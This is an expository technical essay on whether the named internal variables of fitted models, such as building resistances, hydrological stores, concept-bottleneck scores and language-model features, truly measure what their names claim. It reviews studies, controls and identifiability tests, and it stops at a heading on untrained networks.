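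Profiles can test part of it. *Parameter estimation for externally simulated thermal network models* extends them to pairs of parameters. The analyst fixes two parameters, refits the rest, and draws a contour map of the misfit. A long valley on the map shows that the two parameters can compensate for each other, as R and C partly do in the heated room. *Sensor placement and parameter identifiability in grey-box models of building thermal behaviour* uses the same maps to study how temperature sensor position affects identifiability, and advises checking identifiability before treating the parameter values as physical constants.

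A fitted resistance can have a good profile without being the wall's actual resistance. *Is stochastic grey-box modelling suited for physical properties estimation of building components* (Deconinck and Roels, 2017) addresses this problem for on-site measurements. Stochastic models include random disturbances in their equations to allow for some of the heat flows that the modeller has left out. But disturbances centred on zero do not represent a steady source of heat such as the sun.

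Suppose the room's true resistance is 10 degrees per kW, so keeping it 20 degrees warmer than outside takes 2 kW. Sunlight supplies an average of 0.5 kW and the heater supplies the other 1.5 kW. An engineer who ignores the sun calculates 20/1.5 = 13.3 and concludes that the room is a third better insulated than it is. A longer record of similar weather will only narrow the interval around 13.3. Fitting sunny and overcast weeks separately would show the error, as fitting separate ranges of effort did for the machine.

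Even the correct total of 10 includes draughts, so it is not the resistance of the walls alone. If the walls have a resistance of 12.5, they lose 80 watts per degree. If draughts carry out another 20, the total heat loss is 100 watts per degree, and the fitted resistance is 10. An accurate name for it would be "resistance of the building, including draughts".

The internal parts of a larger network are harder to name. A common model of a wall puts all its capacity at one point, with a resistance on either side. In steady conditions the heat flow depends only on the sum of the two resistances, so a long record can determine the sum well. The split between them can be estimated only from changes in temperature. A real wall also has no such point, because its mass is spread through its thickness. The fitted capacity depends on how fast the temperature changes, too. A daily temperature swing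 fades to about a third of its size within about 12 centimetres of brick, while a weekly swing takes about 30 centimetres to fade as much. The same thick wall can therefore have a larger fitted capacity in a record dominated by slow changes in the weather than in one dominated by day and night.

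## Testing a name against outside measurements

An engineer who doubts that a fitted resistance belongs to the wall can measure the wall. Modellers can check any named variable this way if somebody has recorded the real quantity. For example, they might train a model on river flow and then compare its "soil moisture" with soil data not used in training. A match looks like strong evidence for the name, because the model was not trained to match those data.

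A match with outside measurements is strong evidence for a variable's name only if a wrongly named variable would have matched less well. The simplest way to find out is to build a model in which the name is plainly wrong and run the same comparison. Hydrologists have done this for British rivers, and the wrongly named variable matched almost as well as the correctly named one.

### A sensible river model and a nonsensical one

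Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, combined a conventional river model with a neural network. The conventional part, the Simple Hydrological Model, represents the land that drains into a river (its basin) as five stores of water. One holds snow, one holds soil moisture, and three release water to the river at different speeds. The slowest of these is the baseflow store, which keeps rivers running in dry weather. The soil store passes on part of the water that enters it:

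outflow = inflow × (S/S_max)^β

Here S is the water in the soil, S_max is the soil's capacity, and β sets how sharply the outflow rises as the soil fills. If the soil is half full and β is 2, a quarter of the incoming water flows on and the rest stays.

The model has eight parameters, and hydrologists normally fit one constant value for each. In the hybrid, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) supplies new values for all eight every day, within set limits, using the daily weather and some fixed facts about the basin. An LSTM reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues trained the hybrid on flow records from 1980 to 1997 and tested it on records from 1998 to 2008.

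They also built two alternative models. One replaced the five stores with a single bucket. The other was deliberately implausible, with rain and melted snow entering the baseflow store first, then passing through a second store, and reaching the soil last.

The flow score is the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the observed flow from its mean. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average flow scores 0. The table gives each model's median flow score over 669 basins and the median correlation between its "soil moisture" and the reference data described below.

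| Structure | Flow score, constant parameters | Flow score, network sets parameters | Soil moisture correlation, with network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Hydrological Model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Implausible | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| None (network alone) | – | 0.87 | 0.90, using a trained probe |

With constant parameters, the flow scores put the structures in the order a hydrologist would. When the network sets the parameters, the single bucket scores higher than the full model, and even the implausible hybrid scores higher than the sensible model with constant parameters in 60 per cent of basins. The network compensates for what the equations lack, much as a network added to a formula can absorb a physical term. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues therefore advise against using flow scores to choose between structures in hybrids of this kind.

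The equations did impose one real restriction by forcing the sensible hybrid to conserve water. It scored below zero in 44 basins, compared with 3 for the network alone, and 37 of the 44 were also among the worst basins for the Simple Hydrological Model without a network. This pattern suggests faulty weather data. A plain network can learn to correct for a rain record that is always too low, but the hybrid can't add the missing water.

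### Why the implausible model matched the soil data

The reference data came not from soil samples but from ERA5-Land, a reanalysis that reconstructs past conditions by running a land model on past weather. ERA5-Land covers four depths, and Acuña Espinoza and colleagues reported results for the layer from 28 to 100 centimetres, which gave the highest correlations for every model.

The sensible hybrid's correlation of 0.86 is weaker evidence for the name "soil moisture" than it looks, because the implausible hybrid reached 0.85 with a soil store in the wrong place, and the single bucket reached 0.82 with one store representing all the water in the basin. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues explain that soil moisture depends strongly on rain and evaporation, which all the models receive as inputs. Almost any store that fills when it rains and loses water to evaporation will rise and fall at roughly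 the same times as the reference data, which depend on the weather in the same way.

The Simple Hydrological Model with constant parameters also had a correlation of 0.86, so adding the network greatly improved the flow score but not the soil moisture, the variable that is supposed to make the hybrid interpretable. The highest correlation, 0.90, came from earlier work by Lees and colleagues, who trained a small model (a probe) to estimate soil moisture from the internal state of a plain LSTM. Unlike the hybrids, their probe was trained on soil data.

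Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also found evidence that the network uses a sound structure consistently. Soil moisture in the sensible hybrid had a median correlation of 0.96 with soil moisture in the same model with constant parameters, so the network had not turned the soil store into something else. In one basin, the parameters also varied sensibly with the seasons. S_max and β rose in dry periods, which held water back in the soil, and fell in wet ones. In another basin, where the network had raised the flow score from 0.73 to 0.90, most of the parameters changed rapidly. The researchers interpret these rapid changes as compensation for processes missing from the equations, and conclude that the hybrid keeps only part of its physical interpretability.

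The 0.96 correlation also needs a control, because two models given the same rain will agree to some extent whatever their structure. The paper does not report how well the implausible hybrid's soil store correlates with the sensible model's. If that correlation were 0.93, for example, the 0.96 would mean little.

### Measuring the network's share of the work

Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, retrained these models and used *entropy* to measure how widely the activations inside each network vary. If a hybrid's equations were exactly right, the network could output the same parameter values every day. If the equations are wrong, the network has to vary the parameters to compensate, and its activations vary too.

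Each network has 64 hidden units with values between −1 and 1, so its state on any day is a point in a 64-dimensional space. The program estimates the entropy from the distances between neighbouring points, and more widely spread points give a higher value. For a single unit spread evenly over a band of width w, the entropy is the natural logarithm of w, which is 0 for a band of width 1 and −2.3 for a band of width 0.1.

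A single entropy value means little, so each hybrid is compared with a plain LSTM of the same size that predicts flow directly. If the hybrid has lower entropy than the plain LSTM, its equations seem to help the network somewhat, and if it has higher entropy, they have made the network's task harder.

They had first tried measuring the entropy of the parameters themselves. That gave misleading comparisons between models with different numbers of parameters, because an extra parameter that hardly changes lowers the total entropy. A model with one superfluous parameter ranked above the true model.

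#### Simulated rivers

To test the method, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues simulated river flow from a single store with three constant parameters. They then trained hybrids with different structures on that flow, using five random starts for each. All of them fitted almost perfectly, so the flow score could not distinguish them, but the parameters and the entropy could:

- With the true structure, the parameters stayed almost constant at their true values, and the entropy was the lowest of all.
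- With an unnecessary threshold added, the network set the threshold to zero and recovered the other three parameters. The entropy was still below that of the plain LSTM.
- With the wrong outflow formula, the parameter that sets how slowly the store empties rose when the flow was low and fell when it was high, and the entropy was above that of the plain LSTM. Adding a second store that the true system lacked raised it further.

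#### Real rivers

The results for 671 real basins were much less tidy. The table gives the median entropy and the width of the band that each unit would cover if all 64 moved independently and evenly. The units don't move that way, so the widths are only a rough guide to how large the differences are.

| Model | Median entropy | Equivalent band width |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | −151.2 | 0.094 |
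| Implausible hybrid | −128.2 | 0.135 |
| Sensible hybrid | −113.1 | 0.171 |
| Single-bucket hybrid | −111.0 | 0.177 |

The plain LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91 per cent of basins, so adding equations usually made prediction harder. The sensible hybrid had the lowest entropy in only 8 basins. Among the hybrids, the implausible one had the lowest median entropy.

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues traced the reason in basin 73014, where the implausible hybrid had the lowest entropy of the four models. The network had changed the hybrid's structure in effect. It disabled the baseflow store by adjusting the store's parameter so that its contents stayed almost level. It also kept the soil's capacity S_max close to its contents S. When the two are equal, S/S_max is 1, and all the incoming water passes through whatever the value of β. The hybrid therefore behaved roughly like one store with a delay,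 which predicted the flow well.

The sensible hybrid had also changed in the same basin, where its baseflow store went unused and most of the water left through the fastest store. Its predicted flow looked much like the constant-parameter model's, so nobody could have noticed the change from the predictions. A hydrologist who reported this hybrid's "baseflow" would have been reporting a quantity the model no longer used.

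Letting only β vary did not solve the problem. The flow score was only slightly higher than the constant-parameter model's, and the entropy was higher than when all eight parameters varied, because the network had to make every correction through β.

The conference abstract *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?* (Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues, 2026) calls it "risky at best" to claim that a model is interpretable because it contains prescribed constraints. The results from basin 73014 support this warning. The equations were still in the code and the stores had kept their names, but some stores no longer did what their names implied.

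### What the reviewers disputed

In the published reviews of the 2026 paper, an anonymous referee asked how the internal variables could agree with observations if the hybrids ignored physics. In *Reply to RC2*, Alvarez Chaves (2025) pointed to the implausible hybrid's correlation of 0.85. He explained that matching soil moisture is not a particularly hard test, because soil gets wetter when it rains and drier when it doesn't.

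The referee's stronger objection was that entropy measures variability, not correctness. Parameters might need to vary because the data are noisy, and a network might have low entropy because it has learned an easy way around a bad component. Georgios Blougouras and Shijie Jiang, who together reviewed Álvarez Chaves's *When physics gets in the way* (2026), made a similar point in its public discussion. They wrote that when a model has only river flow to match, low entropy may just mean that errors in different parts of the model offset one another.

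In the second round, Álvarez Chaves and his co-authors, in *Author's response* (2025), maintained that low entropy indicates an adequate physical representation. One of their two examples was basin 85001, where the sensible model scored 0.900 with constant parameters and 0.923 with the network. The hybrid's entropy there was −133, compared with −119 for the plain LSTM. The network had little to correct in this basin, so the case for the model's structure is fairly good.

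But that argument depends heavily on the constant-parameter score. Low entropy alone would also favour the implausible hybrid in basin 73014, so the referees were right that low entropy does not show that a structure is correct. The published paper acknowledges this and recommends inspecting the parameters as well. If they are nearly constant, the equations are probably adequate, but if they follow odd patterns, the network has probably rewritten the model.

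Blougouras and Jiang also asked whether the results depend on the size of the network. Álvarez Chaves (2025), in *Reply to RC1*, said that the entropy values do but the ranking does not, since an earlier analysis of four models with five hidden units instead of ten had ranked them in the same order. Comparisons across all the real basins are also weaker, by the paper's own account, because the method works best when the models predict equally well, and in many basins they did not.

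The anonymous referee proposed a more direct test of the names, which was to simulate a river together with its soil moisture, snow and evaporation, train an implausible hybrid on the flow alone, and see whether it recovers the other three. The experiment would be worth doing because entropy measures how much a network has intervened, but not whether a particular store still holds the right amount of water. Alvarez Chaves left it for future work. The referee still declined to support publication after the second round, and the editor accepted the paper in December 2025.

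### Harder tests for a name

#### Controls and shared drivers

Any comparison with outside data should include at least one control, a model whose named variable is wrong by design. The modeller can put the stores in the wrong order, as in the British study's implausible hybrid, or use a simple store that fills with rain, empties through evaporation and is not trained on river flow. The useful figure is how much better the real model matches the outside data than the control does. For soil moisture in Britain, the margin over the implausible hybrid was 0.01.

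A margin that small could easily be due to chance. Retraining each model from several random starts would show how much the correlation varies between runs. The modeller could also compare the named variable across runs, as Loman and Baker compared learned functions. If it differed between runs, that would be evidence against the name. Agreement would provide little support for the name, since ten copies of the implausible hybrid might agree very well.

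The modeller should also remove the effect of anything that drives both series. Suppose the model's soil moisture and the reference share an identical seasonal cycle that accounts for 86 per cent of the variance of each, and the remaining 14 per cent is unrelated. Their correlation is then 0.86, although only the seasonal cycle matches. Subtracting the average for each calendar date from both series would reduce the correlation to zero. A stricter test also removes the part of each series that can be predicted from recent rain and evaporation.

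Neither of the British studies reports this test. Because rain does cause soil moisture, removing its effect also removes part of the signal, so a low correlation afterwards may mean only that the reference is too crude to test the name. A better design compares places with the same weather and different soils. If a clay field and a sandy field lie side by side, the weather can't explain why one stays wet longer, so a model's success in predicting the difference is some evidence that the name fits.

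#### Units and level

Correlation does not depend on the unit or the zero point, so even a perfect correlation supports only a scaled claim. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also rescaled the reference data to run from 0 to 1, so their comparison could not test whether a store held the right number of millimetres.

The level of soil moisture is especially uncertain when the capacity varies daily. Suppose the soil holds 100 mm on Monday and 120 mm on Tuesday, with a capacity of 200 mm, so that it is 50 and then 60 per cent full. A hybrid whose soil store holds 150 and 170 mm gives the same percentages if the network sets the capacity to 300 mm on Monday and 283 mm on Tuesday. The two versions have the same outflow as each other on each day, and the same evaporation if evaporation depends only on how full the soil is. Their soil moisture values have a correlation of 1, but the hybrid's are 50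 mm too high every day, so they would give an irrigation adviser the wrong figure for how much water the crop has left.

An unmeasured level can also drift. Engineers often attach accelerometers to a building and infer its displacement, meaning how far it has moved. If q(t) is a displacement that fits the acceleration record, then so is

q(t) + d₀ + v₀t

for any constants d₀ and v₀, because the added terms have no acceleration. Slow movements are nearly as hard to detect. A sway of 1 centimetre at 4 cycles per second produces a peak acceleration of 6.3 metres per second squared, but the same sway at 0.1 cycles per second produces 1,600 times less.

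*Deep Bayesian Filtering for Nonlinear Structural System Identification* (Liu, Vlachas and Chatzi, 2026) shows how large the error can become. It compares two models trained on ten acceleration channels from a simulated two-storey steel frame in an earthquake. Both had latent variables for displacement and velocity. One learned the frame's stiffness from the data, and the other received fixed stiffness values from a simplified physical model. The table gives their normalised errors on test data.

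| Quantity | Stiffness learned | Stiffness fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Displacement, without movements below 1 cycle per second | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Displacement as estimated | 20.6 | 0.27 |

Both models reproduced the accelerations to within the measurement noise. The first model's displacement was also reasonable once Liu and colleagues had removed the slow movements, but as estimated it was about 50 times worse. The training had left slow motions in the model that shifted the displacement with almost no effect on the acceleration. In the second model, any shift in displacement stretches a spring of fixed stiffness, which produces an acceleration that the sensors would have recorded. (The models differed in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but Liu and colleagues found the slow motions directly when they examined the first model.)

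Removing the slow part before scoring is reasonable if the engineer only wants the size of the vibrations, and Liu and colleagues report both versions. But an inspector who wants to know whether an earthquake left the building leaning needs the slow part.

Even with the stiffness fixed, the second model got the damping wrong. Its three lowest modes of vibration had damping of 1 to 3 per cent, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 per cent in the simplified physical model. The error showed up when the model had to predict the motion from a short initial record without further measurements. The predicted vibrations died away too quickly, and the acceleration error rose to five times its earlier value. Before that, incoming measurements had corrected the motion at every step. Running a model without new measurements is therefore an easy additional check, even when nobody has measured the latent variable.

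#### Response to intervention

An interventional claim needs a test that changes something other than the usual weather. In one such test, a hydrologist adds 20 mm to the model's soil store, to represent irrigation, and looks at the predicted flow. In the implausible hybrid for basin 73014, the network keeps the soil's capacity close to its contents, but it calculates that capacity from the weather without reading the store. It would therefore set the same capacity as before, and the extra 20 mm would spill into the river at once. In a real dry field, most of the added water would stay in the soil. This error can't be detected from the store's correlation with soil moisture, which is high.

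Climate projections raise the same problem. The anonymous referee argued that physical equations guarantee sensible responses, such as more evaporation at higher temperatures. The referee and Alvarez Chaves agreed that entropy does not measure this benefit. But the guarantee is weaker in these hybrids, because the network also takes temperature as an input and may change the parameters in response. A modeller can check by raising the temperature inputs by two degrees and seeing whether the simulated soil dries out as it should.

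That check can expose an absurd response, but it can't confirm that a plausible one is the right size. For that, the modeller needs records from a place where somebody changed the land, such as by felling a forest or irrigating fields, and measured the soil before and after. A nearby basin with the same weather but no such change would serve as the control.

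## Classifiers built from named concepts

Some classifiers first compute a score for each of several named concepts, such as "red light" or "wing colour", and then work out the answer from those scores. People can label such concepts by looking at a photograph, whereas measuring the water in a river basin's soil takes instruments. With those labels, a designer can train each score to match its name, which she can't do for latent variables learned without labels. But a score can still contain more information than its name implies, and a classifier can reach the right answer through the wrong concepts.

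### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave these classifiers their usual form,

ŷ = f(g(x))

where x is the image, g is a network that outputs one score per concept, and f is a smaller network that computes the answer ŷ. The scores are called a bottleneck because f never receives the image itself. To convert an ordinary image classifier, a designer resizes one of its layers to have one unit per concept and adds a penalty for concept errors. Training requires concept labels, but the finished model doesn't.

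They tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 bird photographs. For the knees, the model scored ten features, such as bone spurs, and then graded arthritis from 0 to 3. For the birds, it scored 112 attributes and then chose among 200 species. They compared three ways of training f and g with a standard network that had no concept labels:

| Training | What f learns from | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
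|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The true concept labels | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | The scores of a finished g | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | The scores of g while g is still training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard | No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck cost no accuracy on knees and between two and seven percentage points on birds.

Its main attraction is that an expert can correct it. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can overwrite the bone spur score and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such *concept interventions* by replacing scores with the true values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, independent training gave the best results, because it had trained f on true values.

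This kind of intervention changes a number inside the model, not the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might be strongly correlated with arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score would then improve the predicted grade, even though reducing the swelling would not treat the arthritis. A successful correction is evidence that f uses the score as its name suggests, but not that g computed the score from the right part of the image, because the correction discards g's output.

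### Leakage

Suppose two bird species, A and B, both have red wings, and the "red wing" unit gives 0.90 for A and 0.95 for B. If a score above 0.5 counts as a yes, the unit is always right. But f can separate the species by checking whether the score is above 0.925, even though the concept "red wing" doesn't distinguish them. This is called *leakage*. If a birdwatcher confirms that the wing is red and sets the score to 1, the model will classify every A as a B.

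Joint training encourages leakage, because moving the two scores apart improves the answer and hardly affects the concept penalty. Koh and colleagues may have seen the same problem in a joint model for grading knees, which gave concept errors a hundredth of the weight of grade errors. Correcting the model's concepts made its grades slightly worse.

Leakage does not lower accuracy, so researchers have had to design tests for it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes an early test that keeps only concepts known to be irrelevant to the answer. The true values of these concepts could not help, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. The paper extends the idea by training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the second classifier is more accurate, the predicted concepts must contain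 extra information.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels keep their frequencies and their correlations with one another, but are unrelated to the images. A model that still predicts well must be getting information past its concepts, which is called leakage. In a second test, the model receives the true value of every concept, and its accuracy falls if it was relying on anything else. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in either test, while an earlier "label-free" design leaked strongly because its final layer could recover the answer from small differences in the concept scores.

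Other measures use mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ the model's version of it and Y the answer. If species A and B are equally common, the true wing colour provides 0 bits about which one is in the picture and the leaky score provides 1 bit. These quantities are hard to estimate, however. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their estimates depended on the type of classifier they used to make them, and they tested the measure mostly on synthetic data.

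A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports how much more information about the answer the predicted concepts carry than the true ones. The plain bottleneck scored 0.052, a version that represents each concept by a list of numbers scored 0.098, and a third design, ECBM, scored only 0.002. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so its concepts don't explain the answer at all. (These figures come from a single training run of each model.)

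The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f, which makes A and B indistinguishable in the example. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that this prevents leakage but lowers accuracy. If the listed concepts don't distinguish two species, a model that uses only those concepts has to be less accurate than one with leakage.

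### Right answers from wrong concepts

Rounding does not help when the concepts are wrong. This mostly happens in *neuro-symbolic* models, where the designer writes f as a logical rule and trains g using only the answers, since concept labels are expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a case where such a model gives accurate answers that obey the rule but gets the concepts wrong.

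The smallest example has two concepts, c1 and c2, each 0 or 1. The answer is c1 XOR c2, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the network reports the opposite of both:

| True concepts | Correct answer | Reported concepts | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The model gets every answer right despite getting every concept wrong. More training images won't help, because the table already includes every case. But correcting one concept would reveal the problem. If the true concepts are 1, 0 and the model reports 0, 1, correcting only c1 gives 1, 1, which makes the answer wrong.

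A more serious example is a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If its network classifies every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should. But if an engineer reuses the network in an ambulance that is allowed to run red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians during emergencies.

#### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count the shortcuts before training. Let α be a map from the true concepts g to the reported ones, and let β be the rule. A model with map α gives only right answers if

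β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g in the training data. One such map is the correct one, which leaves g unchanged. All the others are shortcuts.

If the training data include every combination and the network can learn any map, the number of maps that give the right answers is a product with one factor for each answer. When M combinations lead to the same answer, the network can output any of the M for each of them, so the factor is M^M. XOR has two combinations for each answer, which gives 2² × 2² = 16 maps, of which 15 are shortcuts. In the car example, three combinations of light and pedestrian mean stop and one means go, which gives 3³ × 1 = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts. A network that divides its probability between the correct map and a shortcut also gives the right answers under probabilistic logic, so a single shortcut implies infinitely many.

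In dynamical systems terminology, these maps form an equivalence class. The number of such maps depends on the rule, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the maps the network can learn. A designer can change any of these.

### What each remedy rules out

*Processing objects separately.* If one network reads each bit or digit on its own, it can't use the second to decide what to report for the first. This removes 14 of the 15 XOR shortcuts but leaves the double flip. It works better for sums. Two identical digits d add up to 2d, which is different for every d, so examples of such pairs determine how the network must read each digit. With XOR, two identical bits always give 0. In tests of three neuro-symbolic systems, Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts in 83 to 100 per cent of successful runs on the sum of two handwritten digits, and in every run on a three-bit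 version of XOR. Separate processing reduced both figures to zero. (Flipping all three bits changes the answer, so the flip that survives with two bits fails with three.)

*Covering more combinations.* Processing the digits separately was not enough to make the network learn them correctly when the training data included only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones. A sum of 12 can come from either kind of pair, so the network could swap even digits for odd ones and still get the sum right. The systems' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall with both missed and false detections, were between 85 and 99 on the sums but below 1 on the digits. Requiring the concepts to contain enough information to reconstruct the image didn't help, because swapping the digits loses no information.

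*Adding a task.* Suppose the only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network can then read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Training on the products as well, 20 and 6, rules out this reading. Exchanging 4 and 5 still gives the right sums and products, although the 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues states that only the correct reading remains. Adding the sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because 5 + 5 = 10 determines 5 and the other digits follow. A second task can still be very effective. In one of the 2023 experiments, the digit score was about 0 for systems trained only on sums, 38 to 78 for those trained only on products, and 98 or more for those trained on both.

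*Writing stricter rules.* In the driving example, a designer can add a rule that red and green lights never appear together. If the data include pedestrians at green lights, the network can then no longer label those pedestrians as red lights. Arithmetic doesn't allow this fix, because an added rule would change the sums. People checking rules by hand can also easily miss a shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats shortcuts as symmetries of the rules and finds that some can remain even when the rules exclude every swap of two concepts. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, swapping rock and paper changes who wins, but reading rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock leaves every result the same.

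### When the model learns the rule as well

Most concept bottleneck models learn the rule f from data, so errors in the concepts and in the rule can cancel out. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues call these cases joint reasoning shortcuts in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025). For the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, they count 64 shortcuts if the rule is known and about 100,000 if the model has to learn it.

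They also prove when a model trained only on answers must be right. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The image determines the true concepts.
2. The true concepts determine the answer.
3. The model never becomes more confident by dividing its probability between concept combinations that give different answers.
4. The number of joint shortcuts, counted as above but over pairs of maps and rules, is zero.

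Any model that fits the answers as well as possible then has the intended concepts and rule, except that the concepts may be in a different order and each one's values may be relabelled. For example, a "red light" unit may be on exactly when there is no red light, as long as the learned rule corrects for the reversal. As with the latents for the water tank, someone still needs a few labelled images to match the units to names.

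The experiments agreed with the theory. Adding two digits has no joint shortcuts when the network reads the digits separately, and a bottleneck model without concept labels scored 98 on the answers and 99 on the digits. When the task was only to say whether the sum was odd, the same model scored 90 on the answers and 9 on the digits. Another system scored 99 on the answers in the odd-sum task. Its digit score was 7 when it had to learn the rule and 43 when it was given the correct one, so a known rule helps but is not enough by itself.

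### Whether concept labels settle the matter

Labelling every concept in every possible combination would rule out all shortcuts in the concepts, but this is rarely practical. The real driving data that Marconato and colleagues used in 2023 have 21 yes-or-no concepts, which allow about two million combinations. Adding concept labels raised the concept score from 39 to 61 and lowered the score for the driving decisions from 71 to 68. Some of the remaining error arose because many images lacked the labels needed to justify a left turn. Large pretrained models can supply labels cheaply, but they make mistakes on basic concepts.

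A unit can match its concept label and still detect something else. Suppose that in the labelled photographs, the car in front has its brake lights on whenever the traffic light is red, and only then. A unit that detects brake lights will match the "red light" label every time. More photographs from the same roads won't expose the error, but a photograph of a red light at an empty junction would. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a model can achieve high concept accuracy through such correlations if the test data share them.

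Their bird labels make this more likely. To reduce noise, they gave every bird the attributes most common in its species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labelled "black wings". Training therefore rewards the "black wing" unit for recognising a crow, even if the wing is hidden or another colour. The unit's low error rate shows that it matches the typical attributes of the species, but not that it detects the wing in the image. Corrections have the same problem, because giving the model a bird's "true" attributes also gives it information about the species. Koh and colleagues describe their bird results as optimistic partly for this reason.

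They tested one such correlation by pasting the birds onto new backgrounds. Each species always appeared in the same kind of place during training, and the researchers switched the places for testing. The concept error was about 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent on the ordinary photographs, so the units probably relied partly on the background.

Even perfect concepts don't guarantee a correct rule. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck model to say whether the sum of two digits is odd, but left out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. The table gives the scores for the model's answers on those pairs.

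| Labels added in training | Familiar kinds of pair | Even digit followed by odd |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1 |
| For the rule | 99 | 1 |
| For the concepts | 97 | 40 |
| For both | 97 | 97 |

One rule that fits all the training pairs is to subtract the second digit's parity from the first's, counting odd as 1 and even as 0. It correctly gives 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, but gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. Concept labels alone don't prevent the model from learning a rule like this.

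### The case for named concepts

Defenders of these models can point out that standard networks often do worse. Koh and colleagues trained probes to find the same concepts in standard networks, and the probes made about three times as many errors on the bird attributes as the bottleneck models did. When the backgrounds were changed, the standard network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds and the bottleneck models 48 to 50 per cent. Koh and colleagues reason that several species share each attribute, so an attribute appears against more backgrounds than a species does and correlates less with any one of them. On the knee X-rays, a sequential bottleneck model needed about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network.

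Reasoning shortcuts are also harmless for some purposes. If a user only wants accurate answers that obey a rule, and will apply the model to the same kind of data under the same rule, the concepts don't need to be correct. They do if she reads them as an explanation or reuses them for another task. A designer who can't remove the shortcuts can still warn her about them. A method called bears trains five to ten concept networks that all give the right answers but are encouraged to disagree about the concepts. In the driving example, they would disagree about pedestrians and red lights but agree about green lights, so the user would know which concepts not to trust. As with repeated fits of a hybrid model, agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement.

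Corrections are most useful under conditions like those in the knee study. Radiologists had labelled each X-ray individually, they use the same features to assign the grade, and the best results after full correction came from a model whose f was trained on true concept values. A hospital can check whether its model is similar by correcting one concept at a time on labelled X-rays and recording how often the grade becomes less accurate. Frequent errors of this kind would suggest leakage or a shortcut. To find out whether the "bone spur" unit responds to bone spurs, the hospital would also need X-rays that show spurs without the other signs of arthritis that usually accompany them.

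## Naming features found inside trained networks

The designer of a concept bottleneck model chooses the concept names before training. Researchers who study large language models usually start with a network already trained to predict text and look for something inside it to name. As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, the *activations*, for every token (a word or a piece of one). In the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, each list has 768 numbers. A *feature* is a direction or unit in these activations that a researcher treats as standing for one thing, such as positive sentiment.

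### How researchers find and label features

One method starts with a name, such as "sentiment", and looks for a feature to match it. A researcher collects reviews that people have labelled positive or negative, records the network's activations at one layer, and trains a probe to predict the labels from them. If the probe is linear, as it often is, its weights define a "sentiment direction".

A *sparse autoencoder* starts without names. It is a learned dictionary that rewrites each list of activations a as a combination of a few directions:

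z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc), â = W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. In the common TopK version, it keeps only the k largest. Training adjusts the weights to bring the reconstruction â as close to a as possible. One dictionary for GPT-2 has 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. Researchers want many more features than activations because single units often respond to several unrelated things.

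Nobody can label so many features by hand, so a language model does it:

1. A program collects passages in which the feature is strongly active.
2. A language model describes what those passages have in common, and the description becomes the label.
3. A language model receives the label and some new passages, and predicts where the feature is active.
4. The program scores these predictions. On the usual scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

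A high score means that the label predicts when the feature is active. It doesn't mean that the network uses the feature for anything.

### Labels for untrained networks

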